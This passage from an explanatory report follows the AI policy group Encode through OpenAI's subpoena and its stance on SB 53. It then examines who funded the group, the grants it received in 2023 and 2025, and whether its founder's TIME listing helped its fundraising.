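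Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on fitting the bill to other standards. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, described a letter to Newsom's office in which OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon said OpenAI had already signed the European code, so the proposal could have excused the company from much of the bill, which is hard to distinguish from opposing it.

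Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin kept quiet about the details until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he did not want the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He then described them in a thread on X on 10 October 2025, accusing the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The thread got 6 million views, by Revanur's count. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

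Revanur's statement was much gentler. She wrote that it was "reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion", that the company wanted to be a force for good and that people criticised it "disproportionately". Qureshi read these lines back to her in 2026 and said she seemed to have been intimidated and to be trying to appease the company. Revanur answered that she had also called its conduct well below the standard it should meet. She added that Encode would face OpenAI's lobbyists over every future state bill and needed to be able to work with them.

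Revanur was conciliatory before the viral thread. In September she told the San Francisco Standard that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted "its mission to succeed", but this was after the subpoena, so intimidation could still have influenced her tone. She thinks OpenAI's later support for the Illinois bill, which includes independent audits, vindicated her, though she was careful not to claim that Encode's friendliness caused it. She gave more weight to pressure from OpenAI's employees and outside groups, and to the company's discovery that fighting all regulation was not working. Her case for restraint is reasonable for a lobbyist, but she could have kept communication with OpenAI open without conceding that criticism of the company was disproportionate.

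Revanur said the episode brought Encode "all this attention and visibility that we had never gotten". She thought many people in the AI world had not known what Encode was until then. If she is right, her place on TIME's list had made her known without making Encode known to many people who follow AI closely. She was speaking loosely, since Encode had received national coverage before, but she was unlikely to have forgotten the TIME listing, which was still in her official biography.

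The publicity over the subpoena came too late to help SB 53, which was already law. Encode had therefore won its place in two major negotiations before much of its own field had heard of it, by its founder's account. OpenAI's interest in the group also didn't depend much on Revanur's fame. She was still a student and not yet a full-time employee, and the subpoena's nine requests named Musk, two of his associates and Zuckerberg, but not her.

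## Who paid for Encode, and whether the publicity helped

OpenAI had demanded details of Encode's funders in its subpoena. Encode publishes its funders' names but not the amounts they gave, so most of the public record comes from the funders themselves. The first grant with a firm date came five weeks before TIME published its list. Larger grants followed in 2025, and none of the funders mentioned the list when announcing them.

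### Money before the list

Encode Justice's main early funder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups' funding. InfluenceWatch is hostile to Encode Justice and accuses it of wanting "censorship" of algorithms, but it took the funding information from a May 2023 Politico article. Semafor also described the group's backers as organisations connected to Omidyar "and others" in the 2024 interview that Encode reposted.

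In October 2023 the group's website also listed America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. These organisations mostly support young people or work on race, which suited a student group campaigning against biased software. None specialises in AI safety.

This money went to Encode Justice's fiscal sponsor, Future Incubator, a joint programme of the advocacy group March On and its youth-led Future Coalition. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project without charitable status of its own. It keeps the accounts, usually takes a percentage as a fee and spends the rest on the project. This suits teenagers, who would struggle to set up and run a charity themselves, and lets their project receive grants from foundations that give only to registered charities.

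The arrangement also makes the group's early finances hard to follow. A sponsor normally includes its projects' income with its own in its tax filings, so those filings would not list a separate annual revenue for Encode Justice to compare with later years. By 2025 Encode was receiving at least some grants under its own name, Encode AI Corporation.

### The Youth Power Fund

The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund pools money from foundations and other donors for youth groups working on technology. Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology* (2023) announced the fund on 15 February, when it had raised $1.5 million of a $2 million target. Groups had until 1 April to apply for one-year grants of $25,000 to $200,000. Jaspal Sandhu of Hopelab, a partner in the fund, said that young leaders had the ideas but often lacked "the funds required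 to fuel their work".

Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023) named Encode Justice in the first group of 26 grantees on 2 August. Encode Justice's sponsor, Future Incubator, won a separate grant. The average grant was about $77,000, but the fund did not publish individual amounts, so Encode Justice may have received more or less. Prince Harry and Meghan, whose foundation sat on the fund's advisory committee, called some grantees to congratulate them (Archewell Foundation's *Youth Leaders Changing the Future of Technology*).

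TIME's list cannot have caused this grant. Even Politico's "Greta Thunberg of AI" headline appeared a month after applications closed, although the people choosing the grantees may have read it before deciding. Omidyar's earlier money may have contributed to Revanur's place on the list, since it supported the group during the years of campaigning that TIME later credited.

### The larger grants of 2025

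The Future of Life Institute, Encode Justice's partner in the October 2023 letter to Congress, published a $250,000 grant to Encode on 1 February 2025. The grant was for general support, so Encode could spend it on any of its work, including salaries. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) describes the recipients as young people "mobilizing policymakers and the public".

Four days later the Youth Power Fund renewed its support. According to Susan Crown Exchange's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025), Encode was one of 18 organisations in a $2.4 million round, with grants of $50,000 to $125,000. The fund again did not disclose individual amounts. Dividing the total by 18 would not give a reliable average, because 18 grants of $125,000 would come to only $2.25 million.

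The largest sum came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives money to reduce catastrophic risks. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000 in general support for Encode, with Tallinn as the funder. SFF had already awarded $234,000 of this as a "speculation grant", an advance made before the round ended. SFF cautioned that Tallinn might not complete every recommendation, so the amount paid may be lower than the amount listed.

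Few people were behind SFF's award. Twelve recommenders each estimated how much good each applicant would do with an extra dollar at different levels of funding. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to rely on each recommender. Software combined the two sets of numbers into proposed grants, which Tallinn could adjust. SFF designed the system to favour groups that at least one recommender is excited about over groups that everyone mildly likes.

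Of Encode's $516,000, $504,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, one of the round's two specialised panels. The other $12,000 came from the six recommenders on the Main Track. None came from the Fairness Track or from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views.

To guide other donors, SFF also calculated how its recommenders would have allocated a bigger budget. Encode would have received another $50,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and another $170,000 if it had been $15 million larger (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025)).

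The three grants of 2025 total at least $816,000, more than four times the most that Encode Justice could have received from the Youth Power Fund in 2023. These known grants do not measure annual revenue, because they leave out individual donors and several foundations, and a grant announced in one year may pay for work in the next.

Some of the new money presumably went to professional lobbying. Encode reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses in a disclosure its staff filed with the U.S. Senate (2025) on 21 July 2025.

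### Whose money Encode refuses

In 2026 Encode named seven funders. SFF, the Future of Life Institute and the Youth Power Fund were the sources of the 2025 grants. America's Promise Alliance and the We Are Family Foundation were already on Encode's website in 2023. The other two were the Heising-Simons and Archewell foundations. Omidyar Network is not on the list, although it was still a partner in the Youth Power Fund in 2025. Encode's *Donate* also states a "strict policy" of refusing money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. Encode accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, and says it has received some from employees at every one of them.

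The policy is a sensible answer to the suspicion that one AI company might be paying Encode to attack another, but it has gaps. Pinterest was one of twelve partners in the Youth Power Fund's 2025 round, so a corporation contributed to the pool that renewed Encode's funding. Pinterest would have little influence on Encode through such a pool, and Encode may have adopted the policy afterwards.

The rule about executives also doesn't cover investors. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so Encode's two largest known grants both came from organisations he helped to create. According to *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he set up SFF largely so that other people would decide where his donations go. That makes it less likely that he picked Encode himself, but he is still not a disinterested source of money for a group that lobbies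 on laws covering Anthropic.

Donations from ordinary employees are harder to judge. Mowshowitz expected staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to have a lot of money to give away as they became free to sell their shares. An engineer with valuable shares could give more than a small foundation. Without knowing the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether Encode's employee donors are spread evenly across the companies or work mostly at one.

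### Did the TIME listing raise money?

Of Encode's funders, the Youth Power Fund came closest to citing an honour. When it announced the 2025 grants, it noted that four people in the group had made Forbes's 30 Under 30 for their work on social media and AI. It did not name them, but Revanur had made that list and may have been one of the four. So the fund thought recognition worth advertising, though it mentioned Forbes rather than TIME, and it said it had based the size of each grant on the recipient's capacity and funding needs.

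The other funders' failure to mention TIME is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. The Future of Life Institute gave no reasons in its one-sentence summary, so the omission is unsurprising. SFF published numbers, but Zvi Mowshowitz, one of its three Freedom Track recommenders and the writer of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, publicly explained why he thought people should give to Encode.

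His main reason was Encode's record. He wrote that it had done "quite a lot on a shoestring budget by using volunteers" and had helped with SB 1047. It was now "turning pro" and needed more money, and he thought it had "clearly earned that right". He had made almost the same case a year earlier in *The Big Nonprofits Post*, when the group was still "looking to turn pro". Neither year's entry on Encode mentions the TIME list or Revanur's fame. The other two Freedom Track recommenders, one of whom is anonymous, may have had different reasons.

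Encode's allies in Sacramento also did well in the same SFF round. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, was due $772,000. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, was due $520,000, slightly more than Encode. It had no celebrated young founder, so a group could evidently raise that much from Tallinn for this kind of work without one.

The legislative record is less useful for explaining the Future of Life Institute's grant. In February 2025 Encode's best-known bill had been dead for about four months, and Revanur told Qureshi that many people had potentially written off AI advocacy after the veto. But the institute had worked with Encode Justice since at least October 2023 and would have known its staff and what they could do, which explains the grant more directly than a magazine profile does. The joint letter came out soon after TIME's list, so the listing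 could have made the group a more attractive partner, but the two organisations may already have been working on the letter.

SFF's budget also grew. It expected to distribute $19.86 million in its 2024 round, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), and $34.92 million in 2025. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Encode's share was about 1.5%. The bigger budget made it easier for any AI policy group to win a grant, but it does not explain why the recommenders picked Encode over the groups they turned down.

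Encode's turn towards catastrophic risk does more to explain its support from SFF and the Future of Life Institute. A student group working only on bail software and facial recognition would have been an unlikely choice for either. Mowshowitz's one reservation was that Encode might drift into left-wing causes and end up working mostly on "AI ethics concerns". Revanur had built the group on those concerns, and they had attracted its first funders. He liked that Encode had grown up outside the usual circles of people worried about existential risk.

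Encode had started out fighting racial bias, but the Fairness Track's recommenders chose not to support it, which fits this explanation. SFF warned that recommenders had often crossed the boundaries between tracks that year, so the track labels are only limited evidence. TIME's list did not cause the turn towards catastrophic risk, because Revanur's views were changing before it came out.

Recognition could still have helped in ways that funders did not record. Mowshowitz admitted that he was short of time and that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". For a grantmaker with dozens of applications, a founder's place on a TIME list is a quick sign that other people take the group seriously. The grantmaker might then read the application more closely without listing the recognition as a reason for the grant.

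Small donors are the most likely to have given because of a magazine profile. A reader impressed by Revanur could have donated the same day, whereas foundations have application rounds and staff to read proposals. In October 2023, Encode Justice had a donation page on ActBlue, a fundraising platform for left-leaning causes. Encode acknowledges its individual donors but gives no monthly or yearly totals for their gifts, so the link between the listing and donations is plausible but undocumented. The best evidence for it would be a jump in those gifts in September 2023.
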